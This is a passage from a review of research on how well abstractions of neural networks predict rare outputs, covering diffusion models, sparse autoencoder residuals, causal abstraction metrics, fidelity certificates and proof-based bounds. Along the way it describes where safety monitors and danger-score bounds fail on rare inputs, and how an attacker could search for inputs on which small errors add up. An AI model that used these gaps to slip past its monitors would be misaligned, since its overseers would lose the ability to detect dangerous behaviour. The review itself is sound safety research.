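The error comes from small mistakes at each step as cases fall. To die out, the disease has to go from 500 cases to zero, even though infections outnumber recoveries at every level below 500. Each state is rarer than the one with one more case by a factor of s, the ratio of infections to recoveries. The logarithm of this factor is ln s, but the diffusion approximation uses 2(s − 1)/(s + 1). At 450 cases, s is 1.1 and the two values are 0.0953 and 0.0952. Near zero cases, s is 2 and they are 0.693 and 0.667, so the approximation makes each step about 2.7% too likely. The average error is below 1% per step, but over 500 steps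 it compounds to a factor of more than 50.

The diffusion model is accurate near 500 cases, where the disease spends nearly all its time, but inaccurate at the low case counts the disease must pass through to die out. Doering and colleagues find that the model predicts extinction times correctly only if the infection rate is just above the threshold for survival, so that infections and recoveries nearly balance all the way down to zero. Earlier researchers had found that a diffusion model of this type agreed well with simulations, but all their tests were close to the threshold.

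Tuning the diffusion doesn't solve the problem either. Choosing its drift and noise appropriately can give the right exponent for the extinction time, but Doering and colleagues show that, except just above the threshold, no diffusion can give both the correct extinction time and a good description of ordinary fluctuations.

The direction of the error is also hard to guess in advance. The normal approximation underestimated the probability of a high count, whereas the diffusion approximation overestimates the probability of extinction. This overestimate is cautious when assessing the risk to an endangered species, but far too optimistic when predicting whether a disease will die out.

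### Ordinary fluctuations and deep recessions

Macroeconomists commonly treat fluctuations in national output as normally distributed because output is the sum of many parts. Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Tahbaz-Salehi (2017), in *Microeconomic Origins of Macroeconomic Tail Risks*, checked this against quarterly US output from 1947 to 2015. Three statistical tests rejected the normal distribution, which predicts too few large downturns. When the researchers removed the quarters more than 1.645 standard deviations from the mean, the same tests found no significant departure from a normal distribution cut off at the same points.

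In their model, the logarithm of national output is a weighted sum of independent shocks to individual sectors, where each sector's weight is its sales divided by the output of the whole economy. If the shocks are normal, so is their sum, whatever the weights. If the shocks have exponential tails, which are only somewhat heavier, tail risk in an economy with many sectors depends on the largest weight. Tail risk disappears when that weight is comparable to the typical one and persists when it is far larger. Under a further condition, tail risk persists even though the central limit theorem holds and output is normal at any fixed number of standard deviations.

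Suppose, for example, that one large sector has shocks with exponential tails and accounts for 20% of the variance of output, and that the combined contribution of all the other sectors is normally distributed and accounts for the other 80%.

| Fall in output of more than | Probability | Normal prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 standard deviation | 15.7% | 15.9% |
| 2 standard deviations | 2.3% | 2.3% |
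| 6 standard deviations | 160 in a billion | 1 in a billion |

Two centuries of quarterly data would contain only 800 observations, far too few to tell this economy from a normal one. But the large sector typically contributes more than half of a six-standard-deviation fall, compared with a fifth of the ordinary variance.

Acemoglu and colleagues then put the actual weights of US sectors into the model, with exponential-tailed shocks scaled to match the volatility of US output. Simulated output departed from the normal distribution beyond about two standard deviations, much as actual US output does. When they gave the sectors equal weights and kept the same type of shocks, the tests no longer detected a departure. Data on productivity in 459 manufacturing industries suggest that real shocks have tails closer to exponential than to normal.

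This is good evidence that independent shocks to sectors could produce tails of the observed kind, but such shocks are unlikely to be the whole explanation of deep recessions. In 1973 and 2008, the two years when output fell by at least two standard deviations, more than 10% of manufacturing industries also declined by at least two of their own standard deviations. In the simulated economy, only 0.17% of falls in output this large come with a downturn that broad. A shock that hits many sectors at once, such as a financial crisis, would explain the breadth much more easily.

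The study also shows that ordinary volatility and tail risk can move in opposite directions. If most sectors become less important while the largest keeps its weight, output varies less from quarter to quarter, but a fall of many standard deviations becomes more likely relative to what a normal distribution predicts. Acemoglu and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why the worst American recession since the Great Depression followed decades of declining volatility. If we judge an abstraction by how well it tracks typical fluctuations, we could therefore rate it more highly even as its predictions about extremes get worse.

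### Accuracy along the path to the event

These failures have the same cause. An approximation gives the right probability for a rare event if it is accurate along the paths that lead to the event. Accuracy where the system spends most of its time is not enough.

For a system that moves in steps, this is easy to state precisely. The probability of a path is the product of the probabilities of its steps, and the probability of the event is the sum over all the paths that lead to it. Suppose that every such path has at most T steps, that both models start in the same state, and that no step on any of these paths is more than f times as likely in the real system as in the approximation. Then

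p ≤ f^T × q

The approximation can be arbitrarily wrong about steps outside these paths. But if the paths are long, the factor f has to be very close to 1, because errors compound from step to step, as they do over the tokens of a long answer.

The condition is weaker than a density-ratio bound on everything the system can do. It also suggests that a researcher can start the system partway along a path, for instance with 50 infected people instead of 500, and check the next step there, rather than draw additional typical samples. This test would quickly reveal the error in a diffusion model that had passed every test near 500 infections.

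The relevant paths are those of the real system, but a researcher who searches the high-level model for the most likely path to danger finds only a path in that model. Checking that path against the network, however thoroughly, won't reveal any path the network has through a component that the abstraction leaves out. The high-level model assigns such a path a probability of zero, so the factor f is infinite.

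## How well abstractions fit trained networks

A researcher who leaves a component out of a high-level model assumes that it has little effect on the rest of the network. This is more likely to be true when the links between parts are weak, at least for common behaviour, but Simon thought that very few possible systems have such weak links, and training does not guarantee them. Several teams have looked for separable parts in trained networks, and others have measured how closely abstractions match the networks they describe.

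### Dividing a classifier

Lee, Seong and colleagues (2026), in *On the Decompositionality of Neural Networks*, tried to divide classifiers into one component per class. They made each component by copying the network and training a mask that removed half of the copy's neurons and left the remaining weights unchanged. The divided model picks the class whose component gives the highest score.

A network counted as decomposable if it met three conditions. No two components could overlap by more than 50%, and each had to be at least 30% smaller than the network. The divided model could disagree with the original on at most 10% of inputs near a decision boundary, where a small change to the input can change the answer. The team took these to be the 20% of test inputs with the smallest gap between the two highest scores. The overlap limit is necessary because a pruning method called Wanda disagreed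 with the network on only 1% of these inputs, but its components overlapped by 99%.

BERT-small, a small language model, passed with 5.2% disagreement when it sorted encyclopedia entries into 14 categories, but failed with 21% when it sorted news articles into four. Two image classifiers, ResNet-34 and DeiT-small, failed in every configuration because any mask that separated the components also changed too many answers. Lee and colleagues conclude that language models largely keep their behaviour when divided, but one small model that passed one of two tests is weak evidence for that.

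The 5.2% disagreement rate is an average over the fifth of inputs where verdicts change most easily. It contributes about 1% to the overall δ, and any disagreements further from the boundary add to that. Since p can be as high as q + δ, the divided model can't support a claim about events much rarer than one in a hundred. Disagreement also varied widely between classes, from 1.7% of boundary inputs for the best component to 51% for the worst. The vote among components compensates for much of this, but a monitor that relied on the worst component alone would be wrong about half the time near the boundary.

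### Modules that don't line up with neurons

A network may have separable parts that can't be isolated by masking neurons, because each part is spread across all the neurons. In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) looked for such parts by applying a linear map to one layer's activations. They divided the resulting coordinates into a group for each of two chosen functions of the network and a group for everything else. In the strictest version the map could only reorder the neurons, while in looser versions it could be a rotation, or any invertible linear map with a limit on how much more it stretched some directions than others.

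Saha and colleagues' best evidence comes from small recurrent networks, which process an input one step at a time. The networks were trained on 11 tasks from cognitive neuroscience, including responding in the opposite direction to a stimulus and reporting which of two stimuli is stronger. If these two tasks use separate machinery, erasing either task's group of coordinates should damage only that task, a pattern neuroscientists call a double dissociation. Saha and colleagues score it with an index that rises with damage to the targeted task and falls with damage to the other.

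The result depended on σ, the function applied to each neuron separately. With softplus, assigning neurons to tasks already gave an index of 0.59. With tanh, which levels off at both ends, the index was 0.00 for single neurons and 0.08 for the best reordering, but 0.37 for a rotation and 0.47 for a general linear map. So the tanh networks have partly separate mechanisms for the two tasks, which earlier researchers missed because they examined single neurons.

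Saha and colleagues also studied pretrained image and language models, but with a weaker test. In Swin-Base, an image model, they tried to separate an image's content from its artistic style. For each test image, they found the 99 nearest neighbours in each group of coordinates. With a general linear map, neighbours in the style group were 16 times as likely to share the image's style as neighbours in the content group. The ratio was 7 for a rotation and 1.1 for a reordering. Grammar and meaning separated in a similar way in language models. These results show that each kind of information is easier to read in one group of coordinates than in the other, but not that the network uses the groups separately, because the team erased coordinates only in the recurrent networks.

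A more flexible map also tends to score higher whatever the network does, as Sutter's team found with false variables. Saha and colleagues report control experiments meant to rule this out. But all of these scores are averages over ordinary held-out trials, images or sentences. Neither Saha's team nor Lee's measured coupling finely enough to find a link as weak as the one that made aggregation misleading in the four-state chain.

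### Renormalisation

Physicists have a more systematic way to decide which details they can ignore. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (Greenspan, Berman and colleagues, 2026) proposes adapting this method to neural networks.

Suppose a magnet is a grid of atoms that each point up or down. A physicist can replace each block of nine atoms with a single arrow that points the way most of them do, work out how strongly neighbouring blocks interact, and then group the blocks into larger blocks. Physicists call this coarse-graining. Renormalisation means repeating it, adjusting the units each time, and tracking how the strengths of the interactions change.

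Near a point where the description stops changing, each round multiplies a small disturbance by a fixed factor that depends on the disturbance's direction in the space of possible interactions. If the factor is 2, a disturbance of 0.001 grows to about 1 after ten rounds. If it is 0.5, the disturbance shrinks to about one millionth. Physicists call the growing directions relevant and the shrinking ones irrelevant. Details that affect only irrelevant directions make almost no difference to the magnet's large-scale behavior, which is why very different materials can behave alike at that scale.

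Greenspan and colleagues want a network to have separation of scales, meaning that fine details can vary within some range without materially changing the coarse behaviour. They would like to prove that, given the coarse description, no disturbance confined to the irrelevant directions can change a chosen quantity by more than a set amount. If that quantity is the danger score, this is a worst-case bound on the effect of the residual, and it could support an absence claim. They consider a probabilistic version more attainable, and that version would be closer to a bound on the tail error.

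Applying separation of scales to trained networks is still a research agenda. Physicists have proved it for many idealised physical systems, and in some theoretical limits, such as infinitely wide layers, mathematicians can describe a whole network by a few functions called kernels. For realistic networks the evidence is indirect. Activations vary much more in some directions than in others, and there are gaps between the important and unimportant components of kernels. Greenspan and colleagues take this as a hint that networks treat many directions as noise, but they present the hierarchy of scales as a conjecture. They expect rigorous results first in toy models and under restricted conditions, and leave open which of the physicists' tools will work for networks.

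One obstacle is that renormalisation usually relies on mostly short-range interactions, and it isn't clear what "nearby" means inside a network. Two activations might count as close because they belong to neighbouring words, or because they respond to similar inputs. If researchers choose the wrong definition, the coarse description may be as complicated as the original.

Small variance is also weak evidence that a direction is irrelevant, since a component that acts only on questions inside computer code hardly varies on ordinary messages. Greenspan and colleagues can reply that relevance depends on the quantity of interest, so a researcher who cares about the danger score should rank directions by their effect on it. That ranking is the right one, but computing it requires knowing how the score responds to each direction on untried inputs, which is most of the original problem.

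### Where an abstraction fits

An abstraction that is wrong about many inputs may still be nearly exact on an identifiable group of them. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, developed a way to find such groups using interchange interventions. They take many inputs and test every pair by swapping activations in both directions. They link two inputs if the network and the high-level model agree after both swaps. They then search for a large group in which at least 98% of the pairs are linked.

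In one test, researchers trained GPT-2-small to work out whether "(A and B) or C" is true, where A, B and C are simple comparisons between tokens. An early location in the network seemed to hold the final answer, with an interchange accuracy of about 78%. The inputs that this hypothesis explained well were mostly those where "A and B" was false. On those inputs the answer is simply C, and the location turned out to hold C. The researchers then repeated the procedure on the remaining variables and recovered the network's whole method.

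This mistake was easy to notice because A and B were each true half the time, so "A and B" was true for a quarter of the inputs. If each had independently been true for one input in a thousand, the wrong account would have differed from the right one on only about one input in a million, so its accuracy would have been almost 100%.

The other tests used more realistic tasks. Gemma-2-2B read a list of ten short statements, such as "John fills a cup with beer", and had to answer a question about one of them. The hypothesis was that the model finds the statement's position in the list and then retrieves the answer from there. Only 24% of pairs passed. The hypothesis worked well for questions about the first three statements or the last, and badly for the six in between. A classifier trained on the model's internal features picked out a group of new prompts on which the hypothesis had an interchange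 accuracy of 98%.

Researchers looked for a variable in Llama-3.1-8B that represents the language spoken in a city. Accuracy on held-out swaps was 14%, but about 98% for swaps between two English-speaking cities or two Spanish-speaking ones. The supposed variable therefore worked when the swap left the language the same, and mostly failed when the swap should have changed the language.

For a frequency claim, dividing the inputs gives

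p ≤ q + (probability of a disagreement inside the well-explained group) + (probability of an input outside it)

The last term counts in full because the abstraction could be wrong about everything outside the group. If questions about all ten statements are equally common, that term is 60% for Gemma, so the bound is useless. The division is more helpful for a monitor, which could send every message outside the group to a slower, more careful check. But even inside the group, the accuracy is an average over pairs of similar prompts, and the classifier was trained only on prompts of the same kind.

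Li and colleagues also exclude every input that the network answers incorrectly. This is a sensible way to separate failures of the explanation from failures of the network, but a safety claim is about the network's failures. A developer would have to include these inputs and have enough of them for a test.

### Testing the error measures

A low measured error is good evidence only if the same measure gives a high error for wrong explanations. This is hard to check in a trained network because nobody knows the right explanation. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses ten simulated systems with known explanations, including a gas, a predator-prey population, the 6502 processor from early home computers, and a small transformer, the type of network used in language models. It compares more than thirty measures,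 using both the known explanations and deliberately wrong ones constructed for each system.

Measures based only on matching outputs, or on finding similar information inside the two models, often failed to separate right from wrong explanations. Measures based on interventions did best, but one of them, interchange intervention accuracy, caught only two of six errors designed to be hard to detect. This is partly because it compares only the final outputs, which can match even when the models' intermediate variables differ.

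Only two measures caught all six errors, and both were versions of what Méloux and colleagues call the causal abstraction error. These measures intervene on the variables in the explanation and also add random disturbances to the variables it leaves out. If the omitted variables don't matter, the disturbances should have no effect on the output. Without the disturbances, the same measures missed two of the six errors however many interventions the researchers tried. This gives developers a strong reason to test the residual directly instead of assuming that it does nothing.

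The new measures still average over interventions. Some earlier measures took the worst case, but Méloux and colleagues chose the average because it is easier to estimate by sampling. They report that about 30 interventions were enough to detect wrong explanations in most of the systems, though those explanations failed fairly often. Thirty random interventions have a 96% chance of catching an explanation that fails one time in ten, but only a 0.003% chance of catching one that fails one time in a million.

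The team demonstrated this dependence with the transformer, which ranks the numbers in a list. Their wrong explanation gave the first number the highest rank whenever it was the smallest, which happens once in ℓ lists if a list has ℓ numbers. A 95% chance of detecting the error required about 2.5ℓ tests. The size of the network mattered only through the length of the list, so a common error should be no harder to detect in a large model than in a small one. But by the rule of three, detecting rare errors still requires millions of samples.

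The transformer in this experiment was also unusually tidy because the researchers compiled it from a program instead of training it. Like other measures, the causal abstraction error can be misleadingly low when the abstraction map is complicated enough to produce agreement by itself.

### Confidence bounds on fidelity

Researchers usually report a fidelity score from a few thousand interventions without saying how uncertain it is. They may also check the score repeatedly and stop when it looks good, which makes ordinary confidence intervals too optimistic. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, provides intervals that remain valid however often researchers check the score and whenever they stop.

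The method requires a stated distribution of inputs and interventions and a score between 0 and 1, and it bounds the average score over that distribution. A simple version assumes nothing about how much the scores vary. A tighter version takes advantage of low variance and typically needed 10 to 30 times fewer runs of the network to certify high fidelity.

Asiaee applied the method to a network that recognises handwritten digits. The high-level models kept 256 of the 512 neurons in one layer. In each test, some of the kept neurons took their values from a different image. The swap rate is the chance that any given kept neuron is swapped in this way. The score was 1 if the high-level model and the original network then gave the same answer.

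| How the smaller model was made | Fidelity at a swap rate of 0.1 | Fidelity at a swap rate of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Removing the neurons that vary least | 0.990 | 0.689 |
| Replacing neurons with linear combinations of others | 0.984 | 0.559 |
| Removing neurons at random | 0.954 | 0.521 |

At the lower rate, the tighter method needed only 64 tests to certify that the first model had a fidelity of at least 0.90. At the higher rate, none of the models could be certified at that level. Calling an abstraction "99% faithful" therefore means little without specifying the distribution of interventions. The method with the best scores is also the most likely to remove a neuron that is active only on strange inputs.

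Asiaee also tested published circuits in GPT-2 Small for the task of naming the person who receives something. The researcher runs the model on a corrupted prompt, copies in the circuit's activations from the original prompt, and measures how much of the model's original preference for the right name returns. Circuits of 3 to 13 attention heads restored 96% to 97% of it on average, and the largest was certified above 95% after 357 prompts. Scores below 0 counted as 0, so a prompt on which the circuit made the answer far worse looked the same as one on which it did nothing. Asiaee defends this by arguing that extreme scores can come from unnatural interventions. This is reasonable for estimating an average, but it hides how badly the circuit does on its worst prompts.

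The method also lets a researcher test suspected failures more often and then reweight the results so the average still applies to the original distribution. This found failures faster in some cases, but in one high-fidelity case it doubled the number of tests needed for a certificate. Rare disagreements would take many more tests to certify. Estimating their rate to within a millionth requires about 1.8 trillion tests with the simplest interval in the paper, and even the best method can't do better than the rule of three.

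Better statistics also can't extend the result to a different kind of prompt. *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026), which argues for stricter causal claims in this field, uses refusal as an example. If changing some activations makes a model refuse more often on a set of test prompts, researchers have shown an effect on those prompts, but not that they have found the mechanism of refusal or that the effect will extend to new jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safety training).

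### What sparse autoencoders leave out

Many abstractions of language models now start from features found by a sparse autoencoder, a small separate network that learns to rebuild the activations of the model under study. It converts the list of activations into a much longer list of features, nearly all of which are zero for any given token. It then multiplies each active feature by its own direction and adds up the results. Researchers hope that each feature will correspond to something meaningful, such as a mention of a toxic substance. The difference between the original and rebuilt activations is part of the residual.

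The standard score is the share of variance explained:

1 − (average squared reconstruction error) / (average squared distance of the activations from their mean)

In 2024, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic reported that their autoencoders explained at least 65% of the variance in a middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. Researchers began to call the unexplained variance "dark matter", although the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that they have used the term for several different quantities. Engels and colleagues (2025) found that the error of autoencoders on Gemma 2 9B fitted a curve that levels off above zero as the autoencoders grow, and they couldn't say where the remaining error came from.

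More recent scores can look almost perfect. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, trained autoencoders on ten language models, with 64 active features per token. For Qwen-2.5-7B, the features explained 99.96% of the variance. But language models have a few enormous activations, often on the first token of a text, that are largely the same whatever the text says. In Qwen, these put nearly 99.9% of the variance along a single direction, which an autoencoder can easily reproduce. If w is the share of variance along that direction, then

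unexplained share of everything else ≈ (total unexplained share) / (1 − w)

For Qwen, this raises the unexplained share from 0.037% to 33%, a factor of about 890. Across the models Delisle and Tan tested, between 12% and 33% of the variance outside the main direction remained unexplained. Removing the main direction before training and adding it back afterwards reduced the error outside that direction by a third in Qwen, to about 22%, but by less than 5% in the other models.

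The main direction also makes the features less reliable as variables. In five of the ten models, between 43 and 48 of the 50 most important features had no close match in a second autoencoder trained from a different random start. Of 50 features chosen at random, between 19 and 27 had no close match. The important features probably match less often because many different combinations of features can rebuild the main direction equally well. With the remedy, between 73% and 99.5% of the top 50 features recurred, but only about half of all features did. A developer who finds an "ill intent" feature should therefore check whether it appears in a second autoencoder before treating it as part of the network.

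Variance is only an indirect measure of what matters, because a small error in the activations can have a large effect on the output. A more direct test replaces the activations with the rebuilt ones and measures how well the model still predicts text. *ReSAE* (2026) did this in four layers of Pythia-1.4B at once. In the best case, the average loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct next token, rose from 2.260 to 2.398. This means the model's probability for the correct token was typically about 13% lower. That case used the original activations to rebuild each layer. Replacement was harder when errors from one replaced layer carried over into the next.

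If the test text had come from Pythia itself, the rise of 0.138 would be the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the original model from the modified one. With a divergence of that size, an event that has a probability of one in a million under the modified model could have a probability of about 1.6% under the original. So even this more direct measure gives almost no information about rare outputs, because it is an average over ordinary text.

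The same is true of variance explained. Delisle and Tan also trained the autoencoder on only five million tokens from Wikipedia articles, so a feature active on one token in a million would appear about five times, giving the autoencoder very little to learn from. If the autoencoder missed the feature entirely, the share of variance explained would fall by only about 0.0001 percentage points, even if the feature were as large as the typical variation in the activations.

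## Worst-case bounds proved from an abstraction

Fidelity scores are averages over tested inputs, but a proof can also cover untested ones. Running a network on every possible input would prove how often it is right, but a language model has far too many inputs for that. Some researchers therefore use an explanation of the network as a shortcut, so that one calculation on the weights covers many inputs at once.

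### How an explanation becomes a proof

The central tool is a verifier, a program that takes a network's weights and an explanation of how the network works, and returns a lower bound on the network's accuracy. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, require this bound to hold even when the explanation is false, so nobody has to trust the explanation. A false explanation can weaken the bound. At worst the verifier returns 0%, which is true of every network and which researchers call a vacuous bound.

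Their verifier works in four steps:

1. It uses the explanation to build an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly.
2. For each input, it finds a lower limit on the idealised network's margin, which is the gap between the score of the right answer and that of the best wrong answer.
3. For each input, it finds an upper limit on how much the real network's scores could reduce that gap.
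4. It counts the inputs on which the margin is larger than the possible reduction.

Suppose the idealised network gives the right answer 10 points and the best wrong answer 7. If the gap in the real network can be at most 2 points smaller, the right answer still wins by at least 1 point.

A record of the verifier's run is a proof, so a faster verifier gives a shorter proof. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, treat the verifier's speed as a measure of the explanation's simplicity and the tightness of the bound as a measure of the explanation's accuracy. A better explanation should give a tighter bound with the same amount of computation, or the same bound with less.

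### The largest of four numbers

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) introduced this method in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They trained 151 small transformers to read four whole numbers between 0 and 63 and output the largest. Each had one layer, one attention head and about 8,300 weights. On average, the networks gave the correct answer for about 99.92% of the 16.8 million possible sequences.

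The attention head gives each number in the sequence a weight, and the weight grows by a factor of about 3.4 each time the number goes up by one. The head copies the numbers to the output in proportion to their weights, so the output is usually the largest number. The order of the numbers and a direct path that bypasses the head have very little effect on the output.

The brute-force proof uses none of this and runs the network on every sequence. Another proof needs much less computation. It relies on the fact that the head takes a weighted average, so mixed sequences are never worse than certain simpler ones. For example, if the network is right about sequences such as 5, 5, 40, 7 and 12, 12, 40, 7, it must also be right about 5, 12, 40, 7. The verifier therefore only has to check sequences with at most three distinct numbers, and it assumes the worst-case order for them.

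Proofs that need even less computation use the attention mechanism itself. The head gives very little weight to numbers well below the largest, so the verifier can treat them all alike and assume that the head copies whichever does the most harm. The verifier can also simplify the table of attention scores, which has an entry for every pair of numbers, by keeping the strongest patterns and bounding the effect of the rest. The strongest pattern, in which the score depends only on the number receiving attention, is about 620 times as strong as the next.

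| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check at most three distinct numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also treat small numbers alike | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Also simplify the attention table | 4 million | 67.5% |
| Also avoid multiplying the leftover weight tables | 2 million | 31.6% |

The last two proofs save little or no computation overall. They reduce the computation needed to check the attention table, but checking what the head copies takes as much as before, so the total would still grow about as fast with network size. The networks are the same in every row, so the fall from 99.92% to 31.6% comes entirely from the proofs. Among proofs of the same length, the guarantee tended to be higher for networks whose attention table was closer to a single pattern. This is some evidence that tightness measures how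 well the explanation fits.

The operation counts cover only checking a proof. Some of the proofs that take fewer operations to check need a list of how far the other numbers must be below the largest before the verifier can treat them alike. The simplest way of computing that list took longer than the brute-force proof, although Gross and colleagues expect it would be easy to speed up.

### How leftover errors compound

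Suppose an abstraction leaves out 100 small effects, each of which raises or lowers the danger score by 0.1 points. If the signs are independent, the total is usually around 1 point, and it reaches 5 points on fewer than one input in a million. But someone who knows only the size of each effect has to allow for 10 points, because on some input all the effects might have the same sign.

Worst-case bounds become looser when errors pass through several weight matrices in a row. Suppose the first matrix stretches its input by up to a factor of 4 and always produces an output along one particular direction. The second also stretches by up to a factor of 4, but it only keeps the part of its input that lies along a perpendicular direction. Together they produce zero for every input, but multiplying their two limits gives a bound of 16.

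Gross and colleagues measured this effect in one of their networks, where the attention scores come from multiplying four tables. They removed the strongest patterns and calculated how much the leftovers could change the difference between two attention scores:

| Method | Largest possible change |
|---|---|
| Multiply the tables and look up the largest difference | 1.85 |
| Multiply the tables and use the most the result can stretch anything | 10.7 |
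| Multiply together the most that each table can stretch anything | 43 |
| Multiply together a cheaper measure of each table's size | 2,732 |

On this scale, raising a number by one changes its attention score by about 7, so the true leftover is harmless. A limit of 43 allows the head to confuse numbers up to six apart. A limit of 2,732 is larger than the difference between the scores of 0 and 63, so it doesn't rule out confusion between any two numbers. The last proof in the earlier table can't use the limit of 43, because this step must run in time proportional to the number of weights, and calculating how much each table of weights can stretch an input takes longer. The best limit the team found within that time is 97, which is why the proof's guarantee is weak.

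Some of the loss comes from combining worst cases that can't occur together. If one term is x and another is −x, where x is between 0 and 10, their sum is always zero, but adding their separate minimums gives −10. The team avoids part of this loss by moving the predictable part of one term into the other before taking the minimums. Without this step, the 70% guarantee falls to 35%.

Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation for why such errors don't build up. They suggest that researchers might settle for estimates of the typical case instead of proofs. But this would give up protection against inputs on which the small errors do build up, which an attacker would search for.

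### From attention to whole layers

The original networks had only attention, but most language models also contain blocks of neurons with a non-linear function σ. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) extended the method to one such block, with 512 neurons, in a network that adds numbers modulo 59. Earlier researchers had described what this block does but had checked that description only by running every input.

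Yip's team found that the block approximates the area under a curve by adding up rectangles, one per neuron. The curve's slope never exceeds 2, so a rectangle's width and position limit how far it can be from the true area. The verifier adds up these limits without running any inputs. This limited the relative error to 48% to 70%, while the actual errors were 3% to 5%. The sum leaves out the partial cancellation between rectangles that are too large and neighbouring ones that are too small, which the team didn't know how to calculate efficiently.

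Wu and colleagues used proofs to compare explanations of networks that combine two reorderings of five objects. Earlier researchers had given conflicting explanations of how networks perform this and other group operations. There are 120 reorderings and therefore 14,400 pairs. All 100 networks the team trained were essentially perfect. One of the older explanations gave a lower bound of 0% on accuracy for every network. A new explanation gave a bound of at least 95% for 45 of them, and its proof took about a third as long as checking every pair. The proof was faster because the idealised network treats all inputs symmetrically, so one run establishes its margin on every input.

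For about half the networks, the new explanation also gave a guarantee of 0%. The researchers examined these networks and found that many did differ from the explanation. Interventions had been less informative. When the researchers repeated the interventions that earlier work had used to support the older explanation, they got similar results on a network for which that explanation couldn't be true. A vacuous bound is still only weak evidence against an explanation, because an unnecessarily crude step in the proof may have caused it.

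People had to write all these proofs by hand for each kind of network and task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes a way to automate this with a crosscoder, which resembles a sparse autoencoder but uses one set of features to reconstruct the activations of many layers. The proof goes through the network one layer at a time and bounds the error much as one would for a system that changes in discrete steps. Each layer can amplify the error it receives and add its own.

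The new error is large mainly because several features affect the same neuron. The simplest version of the proof treats each neuron as if only its strongest feature mattered, but in an ordinary crosscoder that feature supplies only about 30% of the neuron's total input from features. Training the crosscoder to concentrate the input raised this share to 80% but made the reconstructed activations about 20% less accurate. For a 33-million-weight language model that writes simple stories, the method gives informative bounds within a single block of neurons but a vacuous bound for the whole model.

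### Circuits with a proved tolerance

Another approach is to prove that a circuit stays close to the full network near particular inputs. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, start with a set of example images and a neighbourhood around each one, containing every image that differs from it by at most a small amount. They fix the activations outside the circuit at set values, such as zero, and require that

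size of (circuit's output − network's output) ≤ β

for every image in the neighbourhoods. This is a worst-case error of β over an infinite set of inputs.

To prove it, they join a copy of the circuit to the full network, forming a single network in which both parts receive the same image. An existing program for verifying neural networks then tries to prove that the two outputs never differ by more than β. The search for a circuit starts with the whole network and considers one component at a time, removing it if the program can still prove that the tolerance holds. For comparison, the researchers ran the same search but checked the tolerance only on sampled images. They then tested whether each resulting circuit met the tolerance throughout its neighbourhoods.

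| Images | Sampled circuits that met the tolerance | Time with sampling | Time with proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects (CIFAR-10) | 46.5% | 0.23 s | 50 min |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 19.2% | 0.31 s | 10 min |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 27.6% | 0.11 s | 17 min |
| Aircraft taxiing (TaxiNet) | 9.5% | 0.01 s | 3 min |

All the circuits found with proofs met the tolerance, and they were on average only 2% to 26% larger than the sampled circuits, though the proofs took thousands of times as much computation. The sampled circuits that failed may exceed the tolerance only very rarely, because a single image in a neighbourhood is enough to make a circuit fail this test.

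Hadad and colleagues also prove a guarantee about the residual. The circuit's output must stay within the tolerance when the activations outside the circuit are set to any values that the network produces on images in a chosen region. Of the circuits they chose by setting these activations to zero or to their averages, between 33% and 63% met this stricter condition. The guarantee is a proved version of the test that Méloux and colleagues recommend, which disturbs the variables that an explanation leaves out.

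The stricter condition also rules out circuits that match the network only because the effects of omitted components cancel out. Suppose one omitted component adds 5 points to the output and another subtracts 5. A circuit without either matches the network perfectly, but putting one back creates an error of 5 points. Under certain assumptions about the regions, the team proves that a circuit that meets both guarantees still meets them after any component is put back.

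### What the bounds say about rare behaviour

The circuit proofs give the worst-case bound that an absence claim needs, but only for slightly altered versions of the chosen images. A similar proof about ordinary messages wouldn't cover a question hidden in computer code, because such a question isn't a slightly altered version of an ordinary message.

For a single absence claim, the circuit may also be unnecessary. If a program can verify the circuit and the network together, verifying the network alone should usually be easier, and the program could check directly whether the score passes the threshold. The circuit is more useful to people who want to ask many questions about the network or reason about it by hand.

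The proofs of Gross and colleagues cover every possible input, but they bound only average accuracy. A network could meet the 95.3% guarantee and still be wrong about nearly 790,000 sequences, including all the ones that matter most. Their method works for any formally defined score, so a developer could use it to bound the probability of a dangerous event directly. But even their best shortcut loses more than four percentage points, and a one-in-a-million bound can tolerate a loss of at most 0.0001 percentage points. The dangerous event would also need a formal definition, and nobody has one for a working poison recipe.

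The verifier also identifies the inputs on which the network is certain to be right, which is more useful than the average. In one network, treating small numbers alike left the verifier unable to settle about 6.9% of sequences, because another number was too close to the largest. A developer could run the network on those 1.2 million sequences. A language model would have too many unsettled inputs to run, but a monitor could send them for a slower check. Unlike the well-explained groups that Li and colleagues found, the settled inputs would contain no exceptions.

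### The size of network within reach

So far, explanations have given useful accuracy guarantees over all inputs only for one-layer networks on small mathematical tasks. The circuit proofs apply to deeper networks, but these are small image classifiers with circuits of about 5 to 66 neurons or filters. Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe informative bounds for much larger models as an open problem, and the vacuous bound for the 33-million-weight story model suggests it still is.

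Formal verification can work on far larger models if it uses no abstraction and doesn't try to cover all inputs. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) calculates guaranteed bounds on the probability that a language model gives an unacceptable answer to one particular prompt, and tests the method on models with 4 billion to 70 billion weights. The program explores the possible answers as a tree, always extending the most probable unfinished one, and uses a separate checker to judge each complete answer. If the acceptable answers found so far have a total probability of 60% and the unacceptable ones 1%, the true probability of an unacceptable answer is between 1% and 40%.

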